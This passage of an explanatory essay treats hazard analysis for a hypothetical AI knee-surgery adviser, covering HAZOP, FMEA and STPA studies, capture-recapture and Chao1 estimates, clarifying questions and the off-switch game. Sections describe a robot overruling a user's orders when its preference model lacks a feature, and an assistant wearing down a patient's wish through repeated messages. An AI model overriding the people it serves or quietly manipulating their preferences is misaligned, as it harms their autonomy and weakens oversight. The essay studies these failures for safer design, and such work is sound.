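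Independent analysts often disagreed too. Reliability here means the share of all the hazards identified in an experiment that one analyst or team found. For HAZOP, it reached 100% in only one of three studies. It fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted the events and conditions that contribute to accidents. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas attributes many omissions to the methods' search procedures, which guide an analyst's thinking but don't specify every step.

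Three years later, Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They judged that HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis and a checklist of management failings would have identified 55% of the contributing factors if a team had applied them to the whole plant. The share was 66% for physical factors, 49% for human ones, and 33% for management and information.

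A wrong diagnosis of the state of the process was among the hardest factors to identify. Of the incident factors, this most resembles a misread preference, because the operator believes something false about the plant and takes actions that would make sense if it were true. The percentages may be too high, since Suokas and Pyy already knew what had gone wrong when they judged whether a method would have predicted it.

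Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018) write in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* that studies done after incidents commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. Accident records contain a disproportionate number of the hazards that teams missed, because hazards that teams find and fix cause fewer accidents. So the finding doesn't mean that a typical analysis misses half of all hazards.

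*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that the local FMEA at a British lung radiotherapy centre missed 13 of 38 incidents (34%). In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), Shebl and colleagues compared the failures that two hospital FMEA teams had listed for the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin with three years of reports in the hospital trust's incident database. They also checked whether the teams' severity and probability scores matched the ratings of the staff who reported the incidents.

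An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. Shebl and colleagues also had to leave out reports that did not name either drug, so a nurse's report of "antibiotic given late" would not have contributed to their reference list. The equivalent for the knee assistant would be a complaint of "unhappy since the operation" that does not mention kneeling or the assistant.

The length of a list can't replace such a comparison. *Healthcare Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a review of 163 articles, found that studies listed from 1 to 388 failure modes, with an average of about 63. The processes differed in size, so a list of 17 may be thorough for one process but incomplete for another.

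Cameron and colleagues judge that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness, which fits all of these results. They consider hazard identification the weakest part of risk assessment and name the quality of human imagination as one of the difficulties. The studies agree much less about how much an analysis misses. The shares found range from about a third to nearly nine-tenths, depending on the system and on what the researchers compared the analysis against.

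### STPA against a fault tree

Supporters of STPA expect it to miss less than older methods. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) tested this on TCAS II, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. She compared her STPA analysis with a fault tree, a diagram that traces one unwanted event back to its possible causes. MITRE, a research organisation, had drawn it for the US aviation regulator. The tree had nearly 300 boxes for a single hazard, a near midair collision, and Leveson calls it the best she has seen for a complex system that depends on software.

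Both analyses began with the wrong actions that each part of the system could take. Leveson found that STPA identified more of these actions and traced their causes further. For example, the fault-tree analysts labelled a pilot's failure to avoid a collision because of information on the cockpit display a human-factors problem, and stopped there. Analysts using STPA also ask what information might be missing, wrong or misleading, and why. A team studying the knee assistant could make the same mistake as the fault-tree analysts by writing "patient accepts poor advice" and asking nothing further.

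The fault tree also lacked the main factors in a real collision over Lake Constance. TCAS and the ground controller gave one crew conflicting instructions, and the crew followed the controller. Leveson's analysis includes this kind of conflict, but she acknowledges that she already knew about the accident and that hindsight may have influenced her.

Leveson developed STPA and ran the comparison herself. The fault tree was a demanding standard, so her result is decent evidence that STPA can add to a good analysis. We can learn little from it about how much STPA misses, because a hazard missing from both analyses could not affect the comparison.

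### Language models as analysts

Engineers have tried to automate hazard analysis since the 1980s. Pasman and Rogers report in *HAZOP* that people judged only about 10–30% of the scenarios from one rule-based system correct and useful. Developers of other systems claimed much higher figures, but nobody had tested the different systems on the same plant.

Language models produce far more material with far less preparation. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o, now an old model, to help with an STPA of an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model went through all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2. Merging similar hazards under human supervision left 50, so each distinct hazard had appeared in some form about 23 times on average.

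Some of the hazards surprised the researchers, such as the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas, so the model added to what they would have thought of alone. But their paper argues for the approach using one example, and it has no independent list of hazards to compare with the model's to find what the model missed.

In their radiotherapy study, Nair and colleagues had medical physicists, quality engineers and software developers each work with four language models. The models proposed 79 new failure modes, only three of them high-risk. A new entry is not necessarily a real danger. Taylor and colleagues judged that about 90% of the hazards on their list still looked significant once the plant had been built. A team using a language model would need a similar check before counting new entries as progress.

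Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and one of the four types of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This guarantees that the model answers every prompt, which is the weakest sense of completeness. But the model also draws up the losses, the hazards and the control structure, and the slots don't constrain that step. If it doesn't list the patient's daughter as someone who types the answers, the tool creates no slots for her.

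Tetteh and colleagues then had the tool analyse itself. They checked its analyses against 29 safety principles for such tools, 21 about the analysis a tool writes and 8 about the machinery around it. With a pair of strong models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, the analyses covered 18 of the 21 and all 8. With a weaker pair, they covered 12 of the 21 and 3 of the 8. The researchers had written the principles themselves and included them in the tool's instructions, so the tool may have repeated some of them. Repetition can't explain all of the coverage, because in another test the tool mentioned the most hazards of AI tools when its instructions contained no principles.

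Tetteh and colleagues found it hard to measure whether a model's output repeats from run to run. In an early trial, coverage jumped to 100%, but the jump did not recur when they fixed the settings that make a model's output repeatable. They describe the tool as stable across models from five companies with those settings fixed, although the number of unsafe control actions ranged from 45 to 183 per system. Their first method for comparing two analyses showed total disagreement because the models had used different names for the same controllers. A later version, which compared words, still showed 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement than a comparison of meanings. They also list familiar errors, including citations of safety standards that don't exist and constraints too vague to test.

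This evidence doesn't establish whether language models would widen the range of preferences that a team considers, and Hong and colleagues' example gives some reason to doubt it. One of their 50 hazards is that the app fails to personalise its recommendations or adapt to users' preferences. That heading covers both a hiker who is afraid of cattle and one who needs a bench every half mile for her father, but a designer reading it would not think of either. Merging hazards made the list short enough to use, but it may also have removed the details that a team looking for misread preferences needs most.

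A language model has more to draw on than a team of five people, because it has learned from text by people who kneel to pray, lay carpets and squat to cook. But if the team asks it what knee patients care about, it will probably begin with pain, stairs and sleep, because people write about these most. Asking again may mostly produce the same items in different words.

A team could test this by having a model write 50 lists of what knee patients might hate to lose, having someone who hasn't seen the lists interview 50 patients, and counting how many new wishes each successive list or interview adds. If the lists add nothing after the tenth while the interviews are still adding wishes at the fortieth, the model is repeating the common ones. The team should also try prompts that ask for unusual patients, since a plain request may understate what the model can do.

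### An estimate from two lists

A team without a reference list can still estimate how much it has missed. Biologists estimate an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and then counting how many in a second catch have tags. Caseley and colleagues apply this method, called capture-recapture, to hazards. The hazards on the first team's list serve as the tagged animals, and those on the second team's list serve as the second catch.

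Suppose two teams separately list ways in which the knee assistant could misread a patient. The first finds 40 and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team has found 20 of the first team's 40, or half. If it also found half of all the misreadings that exist, then its 30 are half of 60. In general:

estimated total = first list × second list / number in common = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams have listed 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different misreadings, so about 10 are missing.

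The calculation assumes that a misreading on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. This is rarely true, because some misreadings are easier than others for everybody to think of. Suppose there are 30 more misreadings that neither team could have thought of, because they concern religious practices nobody on either team knows about. The two lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 60. But the true total is 90, and the teams have missed 40 misreadings instead of 10.

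Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low. If the teams divide the work between them, the estimate can be too high, because a team that concentrates on surgery and one that concentrates on exercise will have few items in common.

Caseley and colleagues had an unusual opportunity to try the method on real lists, because two companies competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle each had to produce their own list of hazards. An independent safety auditor compared the lists halfway through the competition. A second auditor, who had not seen the first one's results, compared them at the end. The table leaves out some optional features that the ministry later abandoned.

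| | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| First company's list | 45 | 40 |
| Second company's list | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated missing | 11.5 | 0.9 |

By the end, each company had apparently found at least 85% of the hazards, and the estimated number missing from both lists was less than one. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the companies' analyses had matured. That may be right, but the estimated total also fell by almost a third, which is strange for an estimate of how many hazards the equipment has. The designs may have changed, or the second auditor may have been more willing to count hazards on the two lists as the same.

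The two companies worked from the same requirements and safety standard, their staff had similar experience, and they spent almost the same time on the main tasks related to hazard identification (344 and 350 hours). Caseley and colleagues say that these similarities add to their confidence in the results. The similarities make it fairer to compare the companies, but they also make it more likely that both overlooked the same hazards, so the estimate of 0.9 missing hazards is probably too low.

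How the auditors match hazards between the lists also matters a great deal. One company listed "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level". These may be different hazards despite the similar wording, because on a battlefield the second could also mean that the noise reveals a position to the enemy. In another case, one company's "human error" corresponded to three separate hazards on the other list.

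Misread preferences would be at least as hard to match. One team might write "ignores her religion" where the other writes "gives kneeling too little weight". If a stricter analyst accepted only 15 of the 20 matches between the knee teams, the estimated total would rise from 60 to 80. The teams would then have listed 55 different misreadings between them, and the estimated number missed would rise from 10 to 25.

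Analysts who identify the same hazard can also disagree about how bad it is. The two companies gave the same severity rating to only 23 of the 35 hazards they both identified. One company rated two of these hazards "negligible" where the other rated them "catastrophic". Differences between the designs explained most of the disagreements.

### An estimate from a log

Once the knee assistant is in use, its developers can use the misreadings that patients and clinicians report to make a different estimate. Suppose the log has 500 entries, and an analyst sorts them into 150 kinds of misreading. Sixty kinds have occurred once, 20 twice and the other 70 more often.

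The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next entry will be of a new kind. If any one of the 500 entries had come last, it would have been new only if no other entry was of the same kind. This is true of 60 entries, so the chance that the next one will be new is about 60 / 500, or 12%.

A second method, Chao1, gives a minimum for the number of kinds that exist. The statistician Anne Chao developed it, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. It uses the kinds that have occurred once or twice, because these are the most similar to the kinds that have not occurred at all:

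minimum number of kinds = kinds seen + (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice) = 150 + 60² / (2 × 20) = 240

The reasoning is easiest to follow if every kind is equally rare and appears λ times on average in a log of this length. The standard formula for rare events then gives two ratios: the number of kinds seen once is λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice is λ/2 times the number seen once. Since 20 kinds were seen twice and 60 were seen once, λ/2 is 1/3 and λ is 2/3. The number never seen is therefore 60 divided by 2/3, or 90. In reality some kinds are rarer than others, which makes the number never seen larger, so the total of 240 is a minimum.

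The two results are consistent because the missing kinds are rare. At least 90 of 240 kinds (38%) are missing, but only 12% of new entries should be of a missing kind. If 90 kinds share that 12% chance, each accounts for about one entry in 750 on average. Whether a developer should worry about them depends on the harm they do, which neither formula measures. A missing kind could be as minor as a patient disliking the colour of the exercise bands, or as serious as a patient being unable to pray after surgery.

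Both results also depend on how the analyst groups the entries. If three patients have different reasons for kneeling and the assistant overlooks all of them, the analyst could record three kinds of misreading that each occurred once, or one kind, overlooking a reason to kneel, that occurred three times.

| | First analyst | Second analyst, who sorts more broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen | 150 | 120 |
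| Seen once | 60 | 30 |
| Seen twice | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that the next entry is new | 12% | 6% |
| Minimum number of kinds | 240 | 143 |

The second analyst has placed 30 of the kinds seen once into broader kinds that were already common. This makes the assistant seem to have far fewer undiscovered problems, even though the log hasn't changed. The developers should therefore decide how to sort misreadings before they count the kinds. A sensible rule would put two misreadings in the same kind only if the same change to the assistant would correct both.

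The methods also assume that the entries are independent and that the underlying pattern stays the same. If one patient reports the same problem six times, the problem will look common. If the developers replace the language model halfway through, the old entries may be of little use for estimating the new model's errors.

Data on values suggest that there may be many rare ones. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic counted 3,307 different values in about 308,000 conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. The counts had a long tail, meaning that a few values were very common and a great many were rare. Helpfulness appeared in about 23% of the conversations and transparency in about 17%. Many other values belonged to particular situations, such as "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events and "healthy boundaries" in advice about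 relationships.

These counts cover values the assistant expressed in its answers, so they don't measure how many things its users care about. A language model extracted and named the values, and some of the 3,307 may be near-synonyms. But the counts do indicate that a small sample would contain few of the rarer values. A team that read 500 of those conversations would have seen helpfulness more than a hundred times, and would probably not have seen many of the rarer values at all.

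Neither estimate covers misreadings that nobody notices. The 12% is only the chance that the next logged misreading will be of a new kind. Chao1 makes some allowance for kinds that are missing by chance, because they are rare and the log is short. But the kneeling error could be missing because nobody recognizes it as a misreading. Suppose the assistant makes it with 200 patients a year, and all of them blame the surgeon or their own knee. The error would then be more common than most of the kinds in the log, but it would have no entries even if the log grew to 5,000.

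Capture-recapture has the same limit, since a misreading that neither team can think of adds nothing to either list or to the overlap. More work can even make the figures look better while the error continues. As the log grows, the developers will see the rare but noticeable kinds of misreading again, so the chance of a new kind will fall towards zero even though the assistant still recommends surgery to people who pray on their knees.

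## Guarding against misreadings that no one listed

The knee assistant's log can grow for years without an entry about kneeling, so its developers also need controls that work without one. These controls have to respond to something else, such as a treatment that nobody can undo or a request that doesn't fit the assistant's model of the user.

### Asking without a checklist

A checklist covers kneeling only if somebody included it. An open question such as "what would you hate to lose?" lets the patient choose what to mention. The woman might mention her morning prayers, and a follow-up question about how she prays would reveal that she kneels. Asking also directly addresses the silent defaults and silent guesses in the phone benchmark by Ning and colleagues, since only the user knows those details.

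Language models seldom ask clarifying questions unless trained or told to. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took real requests to a commercial assistant and removed details from them. For example, a request to summarise an article's economic implications in five bullet points became "Help me work on this article". Another model played the user and revealed a missing detail only when asked about it. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question in fewer than 11% of the vague cases. Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve one of the seven, Qwen3.5-27B.

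| Version of the model | Asks when the request is very vague | Asks when the request is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With an instruction that encourages questions | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| With training that rewards useful questions | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The instruction made the model ask questions more often, even when it didn't need to. Out of 1,000 complete requests, the instructed model would interrupt about 428 and the trained one about 52. Zhang and colleagues expect smaller gains with real people, who give partial answers, change the subject and sometimes form a preference during the conversation.

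Their training also rewards questions that recover details the researchers had already recorded. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) use a similar method. They start from a user profile, remove the answers step by step, and train a model to recover them by asking questions. If no profile mentions prayer or kneeling, neither method gives the model a particular reason to ask about them.

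*Ask to Be Sure* (2026) points out that a reply can look interactive and still reveal little about what the person wants. It proposes rewarding an assistant for reducing its uncertainty about what to recommend, which would discourage idle questions. But an assistant that is confident in its advice about a knee should become less certain when the user's answer brings up prayer. A crude version of the reward could therefore penalise the most useful question in the conversation.

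None of these studies tests a question as open as "what would you hate to lose?" The closest evidence comes from *ReqElicitGym* (2026), in which language models interview a simulated client about what software should do. Exploratory questions worked better than requests for clarification. Prompting the models to reason step by step improved their questions but did not always help them uncover more unstated requirements, possibly because they stopped sooner or kept returning to easy topics. The knee assistant could likewise ask several good questions about pain and stairs without asking about prayer.

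Asking the woman to describe an ordinary day might work better than asking what she would hate to lose, because she would not have to judge what matters to a decision about her knee. She could mention getting down to pray along with breakfast and the stairs, and the assistant could connect the praying with what it knows about surgery. But the conversation would take longer and reveal more of her private life. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a model is good at asking questions, developers could steer it towards collecting personal information it doesn't need, and they recommend letting users decline.

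### How questions affect scrutiny

People check an answer less carefully after the assistant has asked them a question. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options. Everyone then received one response that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement. For example, a faulty response might recommend a lock that the user could install herself, as she wanted, but that would arrive a week after her deadline.

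| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance is a benefit, because the assistant had used people's answers and left them less to change. But they also accepted more mistakes. Among those who answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty response when the error was on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was on another topic. Zheng and colleagues can't tell how much of this came from the conversation and how much from the personalised text. The decisions were also hypothetical, and a patient considering a real operation might read more carefully.

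People who had answered questions felt less need to double-check the response as a whole, which is the more worrying result for unlisted misreadings. After four good questions about pain, the woman might think the assistant had covered everything.

More questions can make this worse. Doshi and colleagues note that people who get too many requests for confirmation become used to them and suffer what security researchers call "security fatigue". They propose asking for confirmation only when an action is ambiguous or the stakes are high. Ambiguity is a poor trigger for catching the kneeling error, because an assistant that has never considered kneeling won't detect any ambiguity. High stakes are a better trigger, because the designers know that surgery is irreversible even if they know nothing about the patient. They could require a long conversation before the assistant recommends surgery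 and a short one before it recommends exercise. Patients would then face long questioning only for the decision that most needs it, but this would do less for someone whom the assistant wrongly steers away from surgery.

### Why an uncertain assistant gains from asking

An assistant can also have its own reason to ask. If it keeps a probability distribution over what the woman might want, instead of settling on one interpretation, it can calculate how much it would gain by letting her decide.

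Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that surgery suits the user and has a value of 10 to her, and a 20% chance that it would make her lose something she values more, for a net value of −20. If the assistant recommends nothing, she carries on as before, for a value of 0. Suppose also that she would follow a recommendation without question, but would decide correctly if the assistant first gave her the facts and asked.

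| What the assistant does | Surgery suits her (80%) | Surgery does not suit her (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends surgery | 10 | −20 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Recommends nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives her the facts and lets her decide | 10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

Letting her decide is worth 4 more than the next best choice, so the assistant should do it unless the burden of the conversation on her is greater than 4. If the assistant were 99% sure that surgery suits her, the gain would fall to 0.2, and even a slightly annoying question would not be worth asking.

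Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues prove the general result in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person stop it. If the person always decides in her own interest, announcing the plan is never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the plan could either help or harm her.

The gain shrinks when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child a big red off switch. In the knee example, a woman who doesn't know that surgery affects kneeling may approve an operation that doesn't suit her. If she always did so, asking would be worth only 4, the same as recommending surgery outright, so the assistant has to give her the facts before asking. If she instead turned down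 suitable surgery more than half the time, perhaps out of nerves, asking would be worse than recommending surgery.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Designers still can't solve the problem by making an assistant doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot provides less value when it is more uncertain than its evidence warrants, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

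### When the model has no place for the wish

The argument for asking depends on the 20%. Suppose the assistant's model contains only pain relief and walking, and surgery improves both. The assistant then puts the probability of harm at zero and expects no gain from asking, so it is least inclined to ask when its model is wrong in this way.

Further evidence may not help. A system that learns by Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis explains the evidence, then rescales the results. A preference that starts with probability zero therefore stays at zero whatever the evidence, and a preference that is missing from the model has no probability to update.

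In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders and then does what it estimates is best for her. They prove that such a robot follows an order only if some set of preferences in its model can explain it. Here is an invented version for the knee, where higher scores mean a better result.

| Treatment | Pain relief | Walking | Kneeling |
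|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Injections | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Surgery | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the model has only the first two columns of scores and the woman asks for injections. Surgery scores highest if the weights on pain relief and walking add up to more than zero, and exercise scores highest if they add up to less. Injections can never have the highest score alone, so the assistant treats her request as a mistake and keeps recommending something else. With the third column and weights of 1, 1 and 3, exercise scores 8, injections 10 and surgery 6, so her request makes sense.

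Designers who are unsure whether a feature matters to a person should include it in the model of that person's values. Milli and colleagues find that a robot obeys less than it should when its model lacks features the person cares about, and may then do worse than a robot that follows every order. When the model has extra features that don't matter to the person, the robot obeys more often and still does better than one that always obeys.

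The designers can't include kneeling if they have never thought of it, but they could add an unnamed feature for anything else about a treatment that might matter, much like the "none of the above" outcome in Karni and Vierø's model. If they assume a 5% chance that surgery has a hidden net value of −20 for the patient, letting her decide is worth at least 0.05 × 20 = 1 more than recommending surgery, provided she would recognise the problem. The weakness is that they have to guess the 5%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people make mistakes, a robot will defer to them only if it is uncertain, but leaves open how the results depend on the probabilities the robot starts with.

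Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect that a robot's model of a person's preferences is missing something. Their method applies to a robot that adopts whichever preferences best explain the orders so far. Such a robot should follow nearly every first order, because some set of preferences will almost always explain a single order. If it is about to overrule the first order, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should obey instead. In the table, the woman's request for injections would trigger this check.

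The alarm would not go off in many ordinary cases. If the woman says only that she would rather not have surgery, her statement easily fits a model that includes fear. If she doesn't know that surgery affects kneeling, she may accept the operation, which fits the faulty model perfectly.

### Steps that someone can undo

If the assistant can't be sure its model is complete, it can favour treatments that leave the others available. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that a system should do more to preserve a person's future options the less confident it is about what she wants. The knee assistant could suggest that the user try three months of exercise first, since she could still choose surgery if the results disappointed her.

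Kanwal and Tran argue for this principle without testing it, and waiting has a price. Suppose three months of extra pain cost the woman 1 on the scale used earlier, and exercise brings no relief. If surgery would not suit her, there is some chance, q, that she discovers this during the delay. The plan is then worth:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 20 − 1 = 3 + 4q

Immediately recommending surgery is worth 4, so waiting is better only if q is more than a quarter. If she does the exercise programme in a chair, she may learn nothing about kneeling, and would then have three more months of pain before making the same mistake.

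A better trial would imitate the losses that surgery might cause. The surgeon could list the movements that may be difficult after the operation, and the woman could avoid them for two weeks. She would notice the problem the first time she prayed, even if nobody had asked about religion. The trial would not reproduce the pain relief, so it would make surgery look worse than it is. It would also reveal only problems caused by lost movement, and not, for example, an objection to an ingredient in an injection.

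Delay can also close off options. The woman might lose the job that gives her paid sick leave, or the relative who could look after her might move away. Surgeons would have to judge whether waiting could make the operation less successful. The team should therefore ask what each step, including doing nothing for now, makes harder to do later.

The assistant should also make itself easy to correct. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment said afterwards whether they had noticed each planted mistake. They left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time when they had noticed the mistake, and 90% of the time when they had only suspected a problem. They gave these reports after the experimenters had explained the mistakes, so they may have misremembered. But the results suggest that a form for describing what is wrong would miss many people who have only a vague doubt. A button labelled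 "something about this doesn't fit me" would let the woman stop a recommendation before she had worked out what was wrong with it. It would not help if the advice seemed entirely reasonable to her.

### Finding new misreadings in use

When somebody discovers a misreading, the team should add it to the list and look for similar ones. To find others without waiting for complaints, the team could interview a random sample of patients a year after treatment and ask what they miss being able to do. Patients could then report a loss without having to connect it with the assistant.

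If one patient in 100 has lost something important that isn't on the list, interviewing 300 patients at random gives about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one such patient. For a loss that affects one patient in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 interviews for the same chance. The team could start with people who had the operation before the assistant existed, so that no new patient has to suffer a loss before the team learns of it.

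Carmakers face a similar problem with driver assistance, which the international standard ISO 21448 addresses. It covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, for example because a camera performs poorly in an unusual scene. The standard separates driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design. They look for unknown ones with methods such as long test drives and randomly varied simulations, and keep monitoring for them after release. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is a weaker claim than that no unknown hazards remain.

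The knee team could adopt the same goal. Kneeling would begin as an unknown hazardous scenario, become a known one once an interview revealed it, and stop being hazardous once the assistant handled it properly. But this kind of failure can be harder to notice than a collision in a test drive, because the woman may thank the assistant even if it overlooked her prayers.

Experiments can also find hazards before release. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to software that learns by trial and error. Such software is often a single neural network, which an analyst can't divide into separate controllers. The analyst instead splits the task into phases, varies the conditions in each, and looks for those in which the software fails. The researchers tried this on a simulated delivery drone that had to fly around a tree.

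| Wind speed | Flights that got past the tree |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 metres per second | 100% |
| 4.5 metres per second | 95% |
| 9 metres per second | 55% |
| 18 metres per second | 40% |

The recorded flight paths also showed that the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres even in still air, when every flight succeeded. Counting only crashes would have missed this. Senczyszyn and colleagues traced the failures in wind mainly to evasive movements that were too weak or too strong. They then added wind and a penalty for flying too close to the tree to the drone's training, but have not yet reported whether it improved. They acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find every scenario.

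A similar test for the knee assistant could use diaries in which people record everything they do in a day. The team would add one randomly chosen diary activity to each of 200 test conversations and have a surgeon judge whether the advice should have changed. At two minutes a conversation, this would take the surgeon less than seven hours. Nobody on the team would need to think of prayer, because it would already be in the diaries. However, an entry that says "prayed" may not mention kneeling, and the surgeon could miss the connection too. The drone experiment has the same limit. The researchers found the effect of wind only because they had chosen to vary it.

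### A limit on changing what she wants

An assistant could also wear away a wish that nobody had listed, and afterwards neither the patient nor the team might know that it had existed. Kanwal and Tran propose several constraints on how a system may change people. One of them, "bounded influence", compares a person's preferences under the system with what they would have been under some baseline, such as no system at all or a human adviser:

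gap at time t = distance between her expected preferences with the system and with the baseline

The system must keep every gap below one limit and the sum of the gaps below another.

Suppose the baseline is a leaflet about knee surgery, and a patient who reads it keeps rating the importance of kneeling at 9 out of 10. With the assistant's weekly message that most patients don't miss kneeling, her rating falls by half a point a week. Over four weeks, the gaps between the two ratings are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5. If the limits are 2 for any one gap and 4 for the sum, the assistant exceeds the limit on the sum in week 4.

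Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on each gap to control how fast preferences change, but it actually controls how far they move from the baseline. A message that lowered her rating by two points overnight would stay within the limit, while a drift of a tenth of a point a week would break it after about five months. To control speed, the rule would have to limit how much the gap grows each week.

A team can't check the rule for one patient, because she can't both use the assistant and not use it. It could check the average for a group by randomly giving some patients the assistant and others the leaflet. But changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If the assistant made half the patients care more about kneeling and the other half care less by the same amount, the average difference between the groups would be zero.

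The team also has to decide which preferences to measure. A questionnaire about pain and independence would miss a change in how much people care about kneeling. Kanwal and Tran suggest instead comparing what people would choose in a fixed situation. Suppose that after two months, 55 of 100 patients with the assistant would choose surgery, compared with 40 of 100 with the leaflet. The team would have found an influence on their choices without naming the wish behind it. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the test would miss many smaller effects. The wording of the choice could also affect the result, since people favour a treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die.

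So a team can check a version of this constraint, but only for groups, and only after choosing the baseline, the distance measure and the limits, all of which Kanwal and Tran leave open. The result would still not show whether the influence was good. The 15 extra patients might have changed their minds because they learned about kneeling pads, or because they read the same misleading message every week. The team could ask them why, but a patient worn down by the message might sincerely answer that kneeling had never mattered much to her.
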